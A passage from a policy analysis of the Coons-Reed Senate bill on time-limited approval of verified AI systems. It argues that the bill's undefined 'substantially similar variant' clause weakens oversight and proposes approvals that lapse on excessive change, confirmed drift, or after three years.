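The Coons-Reed bill in the U.S. Senate would instead make approvals lapse after three years. Until then, the department would have to monitor each system and test any changes.

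But the bill would also treat a "substantially similar variant" of a verified system as verified, without defining the phrase. A supplier that released a new version every five weeks would produce about 30 in three years, and could describe each as similar to the last. A shared name or design is weak evidence of similar behaviour, since even the classifier that Yan and colleagues retrained on the same data lost 9.2% of its correct answers. A better definition would require a variant to stay within a published limit on newly wrong answers, compared with the version officials verified.

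A fixed approval period is still useful for a model that never changes, because its surroundings may change and someone has to check them periodically. A review every three years is not enough on its own when an enemy can introduce a new decoy within weeks. An approval should therefore lapse when a change exceeds the agreed limits, when analysts confirm that drift has made the model unsafe, or after three years without a new review.
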